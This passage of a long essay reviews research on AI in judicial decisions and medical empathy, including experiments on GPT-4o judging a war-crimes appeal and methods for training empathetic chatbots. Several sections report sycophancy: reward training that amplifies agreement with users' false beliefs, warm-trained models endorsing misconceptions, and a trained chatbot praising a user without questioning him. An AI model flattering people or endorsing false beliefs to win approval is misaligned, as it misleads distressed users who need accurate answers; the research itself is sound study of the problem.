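This approach replaces remorse with things that leave a record, such as a surrender, a payment or a signed letter from the victim's family, so nobody has to guess at remorse from a trembling voice. But a family may sign a letter of forgiveness because it needs money, and a system that only checks whether the letter exists would not detect this. Hardship that fits none of the categories, such as that of a mother with dementia who recognises nobody but her son, would be left to the judge's remaining discretion.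 Alerts about unusual sentences could discourage the judge from using that discretion, because a sentence that properly accounts for unusual circumstances will often look like an error.

Malaysia tried something similar on a smaller scale in 2020, when courts in the states of Sabah and Sarawak began testing software that recommended sentences for drug possession and rape based on past cases. Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer whose client was among the first to face it, objected that judges consider mitigating factors and use discretion, which the software could not do. He was right about discretion, but a judge can adjust for mitigating factors the software leaves out if she knows which ones they are. If past judges had reduced sentences for remorse or young children, the software's recommendations would already include a hidden average reduction for these factors. A judge who then took three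 months off for a defendant's remorse might be counting it twice, while one who took nothing off would still be giving a defendant who felt no remorse part of the reduction.

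## Sympathetic defendants before judges, students and language models

A defendant's remorse can shorten a sentence, but it has no bearing on whether the conviction was legally sound. To test whether judges keep the two questions apart, Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 American federal judges an appeal in which the defendant's character was legally irrelevant. Other researchers have since given the same appeal to language models.

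### One appeal, two defendants

The appeal closely followed a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior military figure of aiding and abetting war crimes because he had supported an army that was committing them. The outcome of the appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove "specific direction", meaning that he had aimed his help at the crimes and not just at the war effort. The judges had up to an hour with the agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one earlier decision as precedent.

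Spamann and Klöhn varied the defendant and the precedent. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who publicly ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. In one version of the precedent, the tribunal had ruled that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction. In the other, it had ruled that specific direction was necessary. Neither precedent was strictly binding, but judges normally give such decisions weight.

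Legal scholars call deciding by legal rules alone *formalism*. *Realism* means letting a sense of fairness, sympathy or policy affect the result. A formalist and a realist would agree about Vuković when the precedent supported his conviction, and about Horvat when it didn't. In the other two combinations, a formalist would tend to follow the precedent, upholding Horvat's conviction and reversing Vuković's, while a realist moved by the men's characters would lean towards the opposite results.

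The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. The figures for law students and for GPT-4o come from later repeats of the experiment.

| Convictions upheld | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vuković, precedent for conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Horvat, precedent for conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Vuković, precedent against conviction | 88% | 61% | 72% |
| Horvat, precedent against conviction | 83% | 60% | 80% |

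Spamann and Klöhn detected no effect of the precedent on the judges, but the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. Spamann and Klöhn later corrected the data because three judges had voted to reverse while giving reasons for upholding. In the corrected data, judges upheld 93% of Vuković's convictions and 56% of Horvat's.

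Nearly all of that gap comes from one row. The percentages imply that only ten judges heard Horvat's case with a precedent supporting conviction, and six of them reversed. When the precedent went against conviction, judges treated the two men almost alike. They also upheld Horvat's conviction more often when the precedent favored him, which sympathy can't explain. The defendants also differed in nationality, so some of what looks like sympathy for Horvat could be prejudice against Serbs.

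A larger experiment makes the main result less likely to be a fluke. In *Judges in the Lab* (2021), Spamann and colleagues gave a version of the appeal to 299 judges in seven countries. The effect of precedent was again barely detectable, and they estimated that it was smaller than the effect of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant.

### Students and GPT-4o

Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the appeal to 91 students from elite American law schools and got "diametrically opposed results". The students followed the precedent and treated the two defendants alike.

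Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, then ran GPT-4o on the appeal 25 times for each of the four combinations. They told it to act as an appeal judge and gave it the full text of the facts and briefs, but only summaries of the precedent and trial judgment, which were too long for it. GPT-4o upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported them and 76% when it didn't. It upheld Horvat's conviction slightly more often than Vuković's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

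GPT-4o therefore behaved much more like the students than the judges, though it was more likely than the students to uphold a conviction against the precedent. Posner and Saran suggest that this difference may reflect its training data, since most real appeals fail. All 100 decisions came from one model, so they show how stable its answers are but can't reproduce the variety among 31 people.

No judge, student or model gave sympathy as a reason for a decision, although it apparently affected the judges. This omission is a problem for anyone who wants to train a model to decide as judges do, because a model trained on published judgments would learn the reasons that judges give. Posner and Saran call this conventional account of judging the "official story". A model fine-tuned on outcomes instead might learn that regretful defendants do better, but it would also learn any prejudice in those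 outcomes. Posner and Saran did not try fine-tuning, partly because they doubted that success on one war crimes appeal would carry over to other cases.

### Attempts to make the model respond to sympathy

They tried changing the instructions instead. In one version, they asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 judges would vote. It predicted that 18 would uphold the conviction in three of the combinations and 17 in the fourth, so its predictions reflected neither the judges' sympathy for Horvat nor the students' respect for precedent.

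In another version, GPT-4o was told to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, "as this is something that real judges often consider". It still didn't treat Horvat significantly better than Vuković. The average difference between its rates and the judges' across the four combinations did fall from 21 percentage points to 18, but this was because GPT-4o had stopped responding to the precedent, which the judges hadn't responded to much either.

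The measure is easy to satisfy, since a program that upheld 90% of convictions at random, without reading anything, would differ from the judges by only 17 points. GPT-4o's written reasons confirm that it had not become more lenient. They often mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation and then dismissed it, in one case because it did "not mitigate the severity of his actions during the war". Two rewordings, one with a question specifically about regret, made no significant difference.

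Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o a famous law article from 1949, in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion. They asked how each judge would decide Horvat's appeal when the precedent supported conviction. GPT-4o predicted that two would uphold the conviction, two would reverse it, and one would be unable to decide. But when they told it to adopt each judge's philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time, even for the two judges it had predicted would reverse it. When told to decide as a realist, it gave a policy argument for the result that the precedent already required.

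GPT-4o responded measurably to the defendant's character in only one version, which asked it to say, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court was right. In that version it also followed the precedent even more closely. Posner and Saran count this response to character as a step towards the human judges, but by their own description GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction of the *sympathetic* defendant, which is the opposite of what the judges did. In a final version, they told GPT-4o that it was a subject in a social science experiment, and the effect disappeared.

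### Newer models

Posner and Saran reran the original appeal 14 times with other settings and models. Twelve of the reruns were closer to the students than to the judges, and the two exceptions both used GPT-4.1. The rates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro differed from the students' by 33 points on average and from the judges' by about 59. A program that always followed the precedent would differ by about 35 and 58 points, so Gemini 3 Pro seems to have followed it almost every time.

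Eight of the reruns used models that could take the full documents, and four of those showed some effect of sympathy, though in one it favoured Vuković. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries given to the other models had removed the subtle cues about character. This explanation is hard to accept, because the cues were in the facts and briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. Instability seems a likelier explanation, because GPT-4.1 went against the precedent at one randomness setting and followed it at another.

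### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

War crimes appeals are unusual, so a second experiment used a more ordinary dispute. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. A passenger was severely injured while her friend was driving. Nebraska law would give her $750,000 for pain and similar losses, but Kansas law capped damages for those losses at $250,000. The materials made either the passenger or the driver more sympathetic, for instance by describing one as a paramedic and the other as a drug dealer.

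The correct choice of law depended on where the court sat. Wyoming has a firm rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both people lived at the time of the accident.

On this definition, the judges followed the law 52% of the time. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran GPT-5 on the same materials 200 times, and it followed the law every time. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time, while older models did so between 50% and 92% of the time. Neither the judges nor any of the models significantly favoured the more sympathetic party, so whatever influenced the judges in Horvat's case does not seem to influence them in every case.

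The 52% figure understates how well the judges did. Under Wyoming's firm rule, 10 of 13 followed the law. The other 48 judges had the South Dakota version, and only 22 of them chose the state where both people had lived. Posner and Saran doubt that the other 26 were all wrong, since South Dakota's standard lets a court consider other connections, such as where the injury happened. But 14 of the 26 clearly were, because they relied on where the two people lived by the time of the trial instead of where they lived at the time of the accident.

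### Error or wisdom

The simplest reading of the war crimes experiment is that the judges erred. Judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings towards the parties, as Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) note in *Heart Versus Head*. Horvat's later regret did not change what he had done or what the prosecution had to prove. A judge who thought Horvat deserved less punishment could have upheld the conviction and left his regret to be weighed in the sentence. The judges' reasons also never mentioned his character, so a prosecutor who lost could not have challenged its influence.

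On the realist reading, judges showed wisdom by bending a rule that would have produced a bad result. Posner and Saran lean toward this reading in *Judge AI*. They argue that if GPT-4o was a better judge than the professionals, then so were the students, which they find implausible. But students could be better at ignoring one irrelevant fact and still be worse at nearly everything else a judge does.

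The accident case gives the realists a better example. Only 31% of the judges applied the cap on damages, though the law as the experimenters understood it required 46% to do so. The sample is too small to be sure why, but many judges may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. The judges took part in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional. A judge's sense that a rule is unfair can be evidence that the rule is flawed, and GPT-5's perfect record contained no such evidence.

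Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, again compared language models with law students in a public lecture in April 2026. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked the audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks AI is unlikely to replace judges soon, but that they will increasingly rely on it behind the scenes. One of his objections is that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. This is a fair worry, but by his own evidence it also applies to human judges.

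For a close call, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." But in all 100 of its South Dakota runs, GPT-5 chose the state where both people had lived, although Posner and Saran think a judge could reasonably have chosen the other. Vos's four decisions involve many questions like this, such as whether a sense of being wronged was justifiable or what is in a patient's best interests. A model that always answers them the same way may appear to follow the law when it is applying one contestable view to everyone.

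### The same remorse at sentencing

Ignoring sympathy was correct in Horvat's appeal. But at sentencing, his regret and his work for reconciliation could count as mitigation, and a formalist would have to consider them because the rules require it. So these experiments don't show that models would fail at weighing mitigation. A strong tendency to follow rules might help if the rules require the model to consider remorse.

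In response to the instruction about sympathy, GPT-4o acknowledged Horvat's good works and then decided the case as if they didn't matter. That was right on appeal, but a judge who did the same to every offender at sentencing would be acknowledging their good works only as a formality. Models that gave medical advice had a similar fault. They acknowledged patients' values but barely changed their recommendations.

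A better test would have a model decide the appeal and, if it upheld the conviction, set the sentence. Only the defendant's character would change between runs. A good judge would decide both men's appeals the same way and give Horvat a somewhat shorter sentence. The 299 judges in the larger experiment also had to set a prison sentence, so researchers already have human results to compare with a model's.

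## How raters judge the empathy of chatbots in medicine

Medical researchers have tested the empathy of language models much more directly than legal researchers have. In a typical study, a doctor and a chatbot each write an answer to the same patient's question, and other people rate how empathetic each answer is without knowing who wrote it. Raters have usually found the chatbots' answers more empathetic. These ratings measure *perceived empathy*, or how empathetic a reader finds a response, regardless of what produced it.

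### Chatbots against doctors and crisis workers

In 2023 John Ayers and others took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer strangers, and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals then rated the "empathy or bedside manner" of each answer from 1 to 5. According to the news site Quartz (2026), the raters judged 45.1% of the chatbot's answers to be empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. The raters preferred the chatbot's answer 78.6% of the time.

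That version of ChatGPT is out of date, but most later studies also found that raters judged chatbots more empathetic than clinicians. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 comparisons from 2023 and 2024, nearly all of them using GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Raters judged the chatbot more empathetic in 13 and dermatologists more empathetic in the other two. Across the studies with usable figures, ChatGPT's ratings were higher by an average of 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. With a gap that size, its answer would get the higher rating about 73% of the time. But the results varied enormously between studies, so the average is a poor guide to what any particular clinic would find.

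Only one of the 15 studies used a validated questionnaire. In that study, GPT-3.5 scored 1.38 points higher than neurologists on a scale from 10 to 50, the smallest lead any chatbot had in the pooled studies. The study included only four patients' emails, so the questionnaire may not be the reason the lead was small. Still, most of the other studies relied on a single item such as "How empathetic or friendly is the response?", and an answer can be friendly without showing much understanding.

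*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports a harder test of GPT-4 than a comparison with doctors, who aren't hired mainly for their empathy. Across four experiments, 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one human reply and one from GPT-4. In the third experiment, the human replies came from volunteers trained to answer a Toronto crisis line. Raters gave GPT-4 an average of 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the crisis workers 3.47.

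The experiment seems to have tested the crisis workers' writing more than the skill they had trained in, which would make it weak evidence against human expertise. Crisis workers normally help people by telephone, where they can listen, wait and ask questions. Only five of them wrote replies, and these scored no higher than replies from ordinary people whom the researchers had picked for writing compassionately.

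### Short answers from busy doctors

The doctors in Ayers's study wrote a median of 52 words per answer, while ChatGPT wrote 211. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, had assistants score the answers to 65 of the same questions without telling them that a chatbot had written any. On a scale from 1 to 3 for how hurried the answers seemed, the doctors' averaged 2.42 and the chatbot's 1.11. The chatbot also offered more reassurance and acknowledged the patient's feelings more.

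A chatbot has no other patients waiting, so it can give thorough answers, which helps someone who is frightened in the middle of the night. But thoroughness doesn't show that the chatbot understands people better. In one study in Howcroft and colleagues' review, ChatGPT's full answers about breast reconstruction scored significantly higher for empathy than clinicians' answers, but its brief answers did not. Long answers can also be hard to read. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots' answers to 100 telehealth questions expressed more emotions than doctors' answers but were harder to read.

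The doctors usually knew nothing about the patient beyond the question. In only two of the 15 reviewed studies did clinicians answer their own patients with access to the patients' records. In one, dermatologists were rated clearly more empathetic than GPT-3.5. In the other, GPT-4 was rated modestly more empathetic than general hospital staff. Knowing the patient may help, but two studies of different models are too few to be sure.

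The comparison closest to Vos's life support example was fairer to doctors. Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026), in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, asked Japanese intensive care specialists and GPT-5 to answer 15 questions from patients or relatives in three invented end-of-life cases, and told both to be empathetic. Thirty doctors and nurses and 15 lay people rated the answers from 1 to 5.

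The doctors and nurses gave the specialists and GPT-5 the same median score for empathy, 3.2, and the lay raters did not clearly favour either. So GPT-5, though newer than the models in the review, did not outscore doctors who were trying to sound empathetic. When other specialists revised GPT-5's drafts, the doctors and nurses gave the revised answers 4.3. This large improvement may come from the draft, the revision, or working on each answer twice. The raters also agreed only weakly with one another about which answers were empathetic.

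### Raters who did not ask the question

All the raters in Howcroft and colleagues' review were observers. Many were health professionals, who may want different things from an answer than a frightened patient does. Some later work has used patients as raters. In *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses*, Chen, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) found that people with cancer also rated chatbots' answers to questions about cancer as more empathetic than doctors'. This makes it less likely that the chatbots' higher ratings merely reflect health professionals' preferences, although these patients were still reading answers to other people's questions.

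This research includes almost no spoken consultations. In one Chinese trial in the review, a nurse-supervised model answered patients aloud at a hospital reception, but the people who rated its empathy read a transcript. They couldn't hear pauses or see faces. Doctors use such cues to work out how a patient is taking the news, and patients use them to judge whether the doctor cares.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE with 100 adult patients at a Boston clinic. They described their own symptoms to it by text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety. The patients were highly satisfied and thought better of AI afterwards. But none of them had the same conversation with a doctor, and the study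 excluded anyone whose complaint concerned mental health, where empathy might have mattered most.

### The same words with a different label

Most of these studies hid whether a person or an AI wrote each reply, which a hospital could not honestly do. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how people's beliefs about who wrote a reply affect their ratings of it. Across nine studies, 6,282 participants described an emotional experience of their own and received an AI-written reply. Those who believed it came from a person rated it as more empathetic and supportive than those who believed it came from an AI did. Researchers call this the *label effect*.

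In the first study, the effect was 0.34 standard deviations. At that size, the reply labeled as human would get the higher rating roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment with 272 people and a newer model and found an effect of 0.47. The AI label lowered ratings somewhat, but both of Zhao's groups still gave the replies more than 8 out of 10 on average.

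Labeling a reply as human or AI matters most for affective empathy and empathic concern. In a study by Rubin and colleagues, people rated AI-written replies that stressed understanding almost the same under either label, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* Replies that stressed sharing the person's feelings or caring about them scored higher under the human label. Zhao found a similar pattern. People seem fairly willing to believe that a machine understands how they feel, but they doubt that it shares their feelings or cares about them.

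Ruben and colleagues separated the effect of the label from that of the wording. They asked 1,454 people to imagine being the patient and rate one of Ayers's original answers from 1 to 5. They misinformed some participants about who had written the answer.

| Average empathy rating | Told a doctor wrote it | Told a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's answer | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor's answer | 2.58 | 2.33 |

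The wording changed the score by about one point and the label by about 0.3, so the chatbot scored higher than the doctors even when raters knew who had written what. Raters gave the highest score to the chatbot's words when they were labelled as a doctor's. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also found that GPT-4 still scored higher than the crisis workers when responses were accurately labelled, though its lead fell from 0.83 points to 0.38.

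Doctors may seem less empathetic if they disclose that AI helped them write. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), people rated advice as less empathetic when they thought an AI had written it. They lowered their ratings just as much when they thought a doctor and an AI had written it together. Kokita and colleagues' raters didn't know which answers combined a doctor's work with an AI's, so those answers might lose some of their advantage in a hospital that disclosed how it wrote them. A judge who admits to using AI for part of a judgment might also seem less compassionate.

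The label effect does not always appear. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had people rate advice to a friend facing a break-up. In their first experiment, with 641 people, the label made no significant difference to the ratings. In their second, with 500 people and much more prominent labels, the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality and affective empathy by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. The researchers had deliberately chosen texts that sounded human. Their raters were also judging advice meant for somebody else, and people may care more about who is listening when the trouble is their own.

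Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants chose to wait just to have a human read what they had written, even though they would get no reply, so a chatbot could not have given them what they wanted by improving its wording.

### Sounding understanding and deciding well

One of Ayers's questions came from a 28-year-old whose cardiologist was checking for a narrowed aorta. The patient had read that people whose condition isn't treated in infancy live to 35 on average, and was "freaking out". ChatGPT called the anxiety understandable, explained the condition and suggested seeing a mental health professional, but never mentioned the figure. The doctor, who wrote far more than most of the other doctors, explained that the figure applied to people who never get treatment.

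In this exchange, the doctor showed more cognitive empathy by working out what had caused the fear and dealing with it. A rater looking for kind phrases might still prefer ChatGPT's answer. Such phrases are easy to produce by following a pattern. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found that between 83% and 90% of the six language models' replies in its main sample followed a single template, while people's replies were more varied. Templates aren't necessarily bad, since doctors also learn set ways to break bad news, but they can make a reply sound attentive when the reply has missed what is particular about the person.

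The usual study would not detect this, because raters score how understanding an answer seems and nobody asks the patient whether it got their feelings right. In the tests of surrogates, researchers at least checked the guesses against patients' own answers.

Ratings of a reply also can't measure everything that Vos's four decisions require. A language model could write a gentle letter telling a mother that a court has approved her son's adoption, and readers could give the letter full marks whether or not adoption was right for him. Another mother might get a cold letter about a decision that a judge had made with great care and a good understanding of her child. Perceived empathy matters to both women, but we can learn very little from it about whether either decision was right.

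No published study appears to have measured whether a decision about treatment, custody or punishment was better because the person or machine making it showed empathy. Research on human clinicians links empathetic communication to less pain and anxiety in patients, but that is different from whether the doctor chose the right treatment. For chatbots, Howcroft and colleagues say that even the effect on patients' health remains uncertain. The lack of evidence is equally a problem for people who think empathy improves human decisions and for those who want machines to make the decisions.

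The Boston study came closest. It collected patients' views of their conversations with AMIE, and it had clinicians compare AMIE's treatment plans with the doctors' without knowing which were which. The clinicians rated the plans about equally appropriate and safe, but rated the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The researchers never showed AMIE's plans to the patients, so the plans could not have influenced the patients' good opinion of it.

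## Training a language model to show empathy

Developers have three main ways to make a language model more empathetic. They can train it to imitate people who comfort others, reward it for replies that human raters prefer, or let it practise on a simulated person and reward it when that person's simulated mood improves. All three can make its replies kinder, but none rewards it for making a good decision.

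### Imitating kind replies

To train a model by imitation, developers collect conversations in which someone supports a person in distress, then fine-tune the model to make the supporter's words more probable. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems with this approach. Good conversations are scarce and expensive to collect, so some researchers have had language models write more of them. The resulting chatbots tend to follow rigid patterns and cope poorly with unfamiliar situations.

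Training rewards the model for writing replies similar to the supporter's. It gives no credit for a better reply in different words, and nobody checks whether the supporter's reply helped. A model can learn that "that must be so hard" usually follows news of a death without working out anything about the particular death.

### Rewarding what raters prefer

In the next method, raters choose the better of two replies to the same message. Developers train a separate program, the reward model, to score replies so that the scores predict these choices. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring replies without straying too far from its earlier behavior.

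Training now aims for the raters' approval, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how a slight bias in that approval can grow. The paper uses "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with a user's false belief. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training favours higher scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

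Suppose, using invented numbers, that a father wrongly believes his ex-wife is turning their daughter against him. A language model initially agrees with him 30% of the time and gently questions the belief 70% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard scoring model, each unit of β multiplies the odds that the language model agrees by 1.5. It therefore agrees 39% of the time when β is 1 and 76% of the time when β is 5, although the raters' preference was only mild.

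In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of replies that agree, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. But their analysis concerns beliefs already known to be false, and in a custody dispute the court may still have to find out whether the father is right.

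### Rewarding a simulated person's feelings

The newest method began as a test called SAGE, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*. A language model plays a person with a personality, a recent trouble, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. The simulated person's mood, scored from 0 to 100, rises or falls after each of the chatbot's replies. The chatbot's result is the mood score at the end of the conversation.

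Wang and colleagues, from the same group at the Chinese company Tencent, turned the test into a training method called RLVER. They used it on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The example below follows a conversation they published, but the scores are invented.

1. **Scenario.** The program picks one of 500 scenarios. An office worker's boss has cut him off in a meeting and said his idea lacked depth. He secretly wants sincere praise and a sense that somebody is on his side, but the chatbot doesn't know this.
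2. **Reply.** The worker says he is a bit down. The chatbot writes private notes on how he probably feels, then tells him that being shut down in front of everyone must have hurt.
3. **Simulated feeling.** The simulator compares the reply with the worker's personality and hidden intention. It concludes that he feels heard but still wants praise.
4. **Score.** His mood rises from 50 to 56, and he writes back. The conversation continues until he is fully satisfied, his mood reaches zero or the turns run out. If his mood ends at 74, the reward is 0.74.
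5. **Update.** In one version of the training, the chatbot tries each scenario four times. Suppose the rewards are 0.74, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.31, an average of 0.50. The program adjusts the model's numbers to make the words it used in the two above-average conversations more probable, and those in the other two less probable.

The table shows the best version's results on new scenarios and on tests of general ability.

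| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average final mood | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Person fully satisfied | 2% | 42% |
| Final mood below 10 | 76% | 9% |
| Average final mood in casual chat | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Maths test | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| Coding test | 26.7 | 28.0 |

This brought a small model close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the SAGE rankings in June 2025 with a score of 82.4. The same training without the private notes produced a score of only 61.7.

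But the same model, DeepSeek-V3, played the simulated people in both training and testing by default, so Qwen may partly have learned what raises DeepSeek-V3's mood scores. Zhang and colleagues compared the mood scores with an established questionnaire about counselling relationships and found a correlation of 0.82, but DeepSeek-V3 also filled in the questionnaire, based on the simulated person's thoughts. The correlation shows that the simulator is consistent, but it is weak evidence of how a real office worker would feel.

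In the published conversation, the trained chatbot told the worker "you showed guts" and described his speaking up as leadership. It never asked what his idea was, and the boss may have been right about it.

Researchers have since tried to make simulated people more realistic and harder to please. The simulator in *EIBench* (2026) tracks anger and trust, and is instructed not to change either very much in response to a single nice line. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains the simulator on real conversations by having it predict what the human user wrote next. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) notes that earlier simulator methods usually rewarded a single aspect of the user's state, and rewards several instead. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes Echo-N1, a system that uses a separate reward model for empathy. With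 it, a mid-sized model substantially outperformed much larger commercial models on an empathy benchmark.

### Why a judge needs a different target

In 66 of RLVER's 500 training scenarios, the simulated person believes he did nothing wrong and wants the chatbot to agree. In another 132, he wants either help reflecting on what happened or a critical analysis of it. In every scenario, the method rewards giving the person what he wants, which isn't always flattery.

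A judge hears from people who want opposite things, and adding their moods together would not help. Suppose a mother's mood would be 70 if her son came home and 5 if he went into care, while the boy, who has learned to show very little, would be at 45 at home and 50 in care. The total is 115 if he goes home and 55 if he doesn't, so a model trained on that total would send him home because his mother reacts more strongly, whatever had happened to him there. Training on the total would also give everyone in court a reason to seem more distressed. Wang and colleagues leave conversations with several parties to future work.

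A judge would do better to score how accurately the model understands each person. The simulators make this possible because each simulated person's hidden intention is written down. A developer could stop the conversation, ask the model what the person wants and why, and reward a correct answer even if the person is furious. If two people are in conflict, the developer could combine their scores using the harmonic mean, as *PERM* (2026) does with its three empathy scores. A single low score pulls this average down sharply. A model that scored 0.9 for understanding the mother and 0.2 for understanding the boy would get 0.33, compared with 0.55 from an ordinary average.

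This would train cognitive empathy directly, but only for invented people, so developers would still have to check the results with real people. It would not teach the model how to weigh the boy's safety against his mother's loss.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

Training a model to sound kind can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They told it to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend". They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and tested the original and warm versions of each model on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

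The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The table shows how many more mistakes the warm versions made.

| What the user wrote | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

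Overall, models trained to be warm were about 40% more likely than the originals to endorse a user's false belief. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of coughing to prevent a heart attack. Most models say this is a hoax, but a warm one might call it "an interesting response".

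To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the problems, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the original models or better. Telling models to be warm, without training them, caused similar but smaller and less consistent problems.

These results are worrying for Vos's four decisions, because nearly everyone involved in them is sad, frightened or angry. Parents who believe an experimental treatment will save their baby need an accurate answer, however gently it is given.

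### A challenge, and some partial fixes

A follow-up by Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, complicates this explanation. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale and fine-tuned three small models on it. One version of the data kept ChatGPT's original replies, and another had warm rewrites. Training on the original replies lowered test scores about as much as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. One model's score on a maths test fell from 82% to 55% with the original replies and to 59% with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues mainly blame the mismatch between the chatty training data and the factual tests.

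Both studies may be right about the models they used. Shi and colleagues' models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the one model of that size in the earlier study was the only one to lose general knowledge. Almost any careless fine-tuning may harm small models. But the larger models that stayed accurate after cold training were less accurate after warm training, which is hard to explain unless the warmth was a cause.

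Shi and colleagues then tried a smaller set of examples that resembled the tests. In one version, every answer was warm. In the other, the tone suited the task, so maths answers were direct, medical answers professional, answers to people seeking agreement firm, and only emotional support warm. Both versions did much less damage. But on a test of whether models stick to what they believe under pressure, the warm versions scored 27%, 22% and 55%, while the versions with matched tones scored 42%, 51% and 62%. Uniform warmth seems to have lowered scores even in a study that defends empathy, though practice at firm answers may account for some of the gap.

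Matching the tone did not eliminate sycophancy. One model chose the answer that matched the user's stated opinion in about 96% of cases before training and 90% after the most successful version of the training. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies.

Shi and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward empathy in the same Qwen model that RLVER started from. In a single training run, the model became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest. Wang and colleagues' checks covered maths, coding and following instructions, so they could have missed similar declines in recall or honesty.

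Warmth is not quite the same as empathy. Shi and colleagues had people rate replies to the same question for empathy, then checked whether automatic measures ranked the replies in the same order. The warmth score that Ibrahim and colleagues had used to track their training matched people's rankings only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Ibrahim and colleagues also had people confirm that their models sounded warmer, so their result stands, but it concerns a friendly manner more than understanding people. A developer could train a judge's assistant to work out what people feel without training it to sound warm.

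### Emotions inside the model

Researchers have also looked for emotions in the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. They find a pattern that appears when the text involves fear, for example, then strengthen or weaken it, which is called *steering*, and see what the model writes. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that such patterns were consistent across a model's layers, different collections of text and several languages. Steering shifted the emotion in the model's writing, even in Hindi, where it worked least well.

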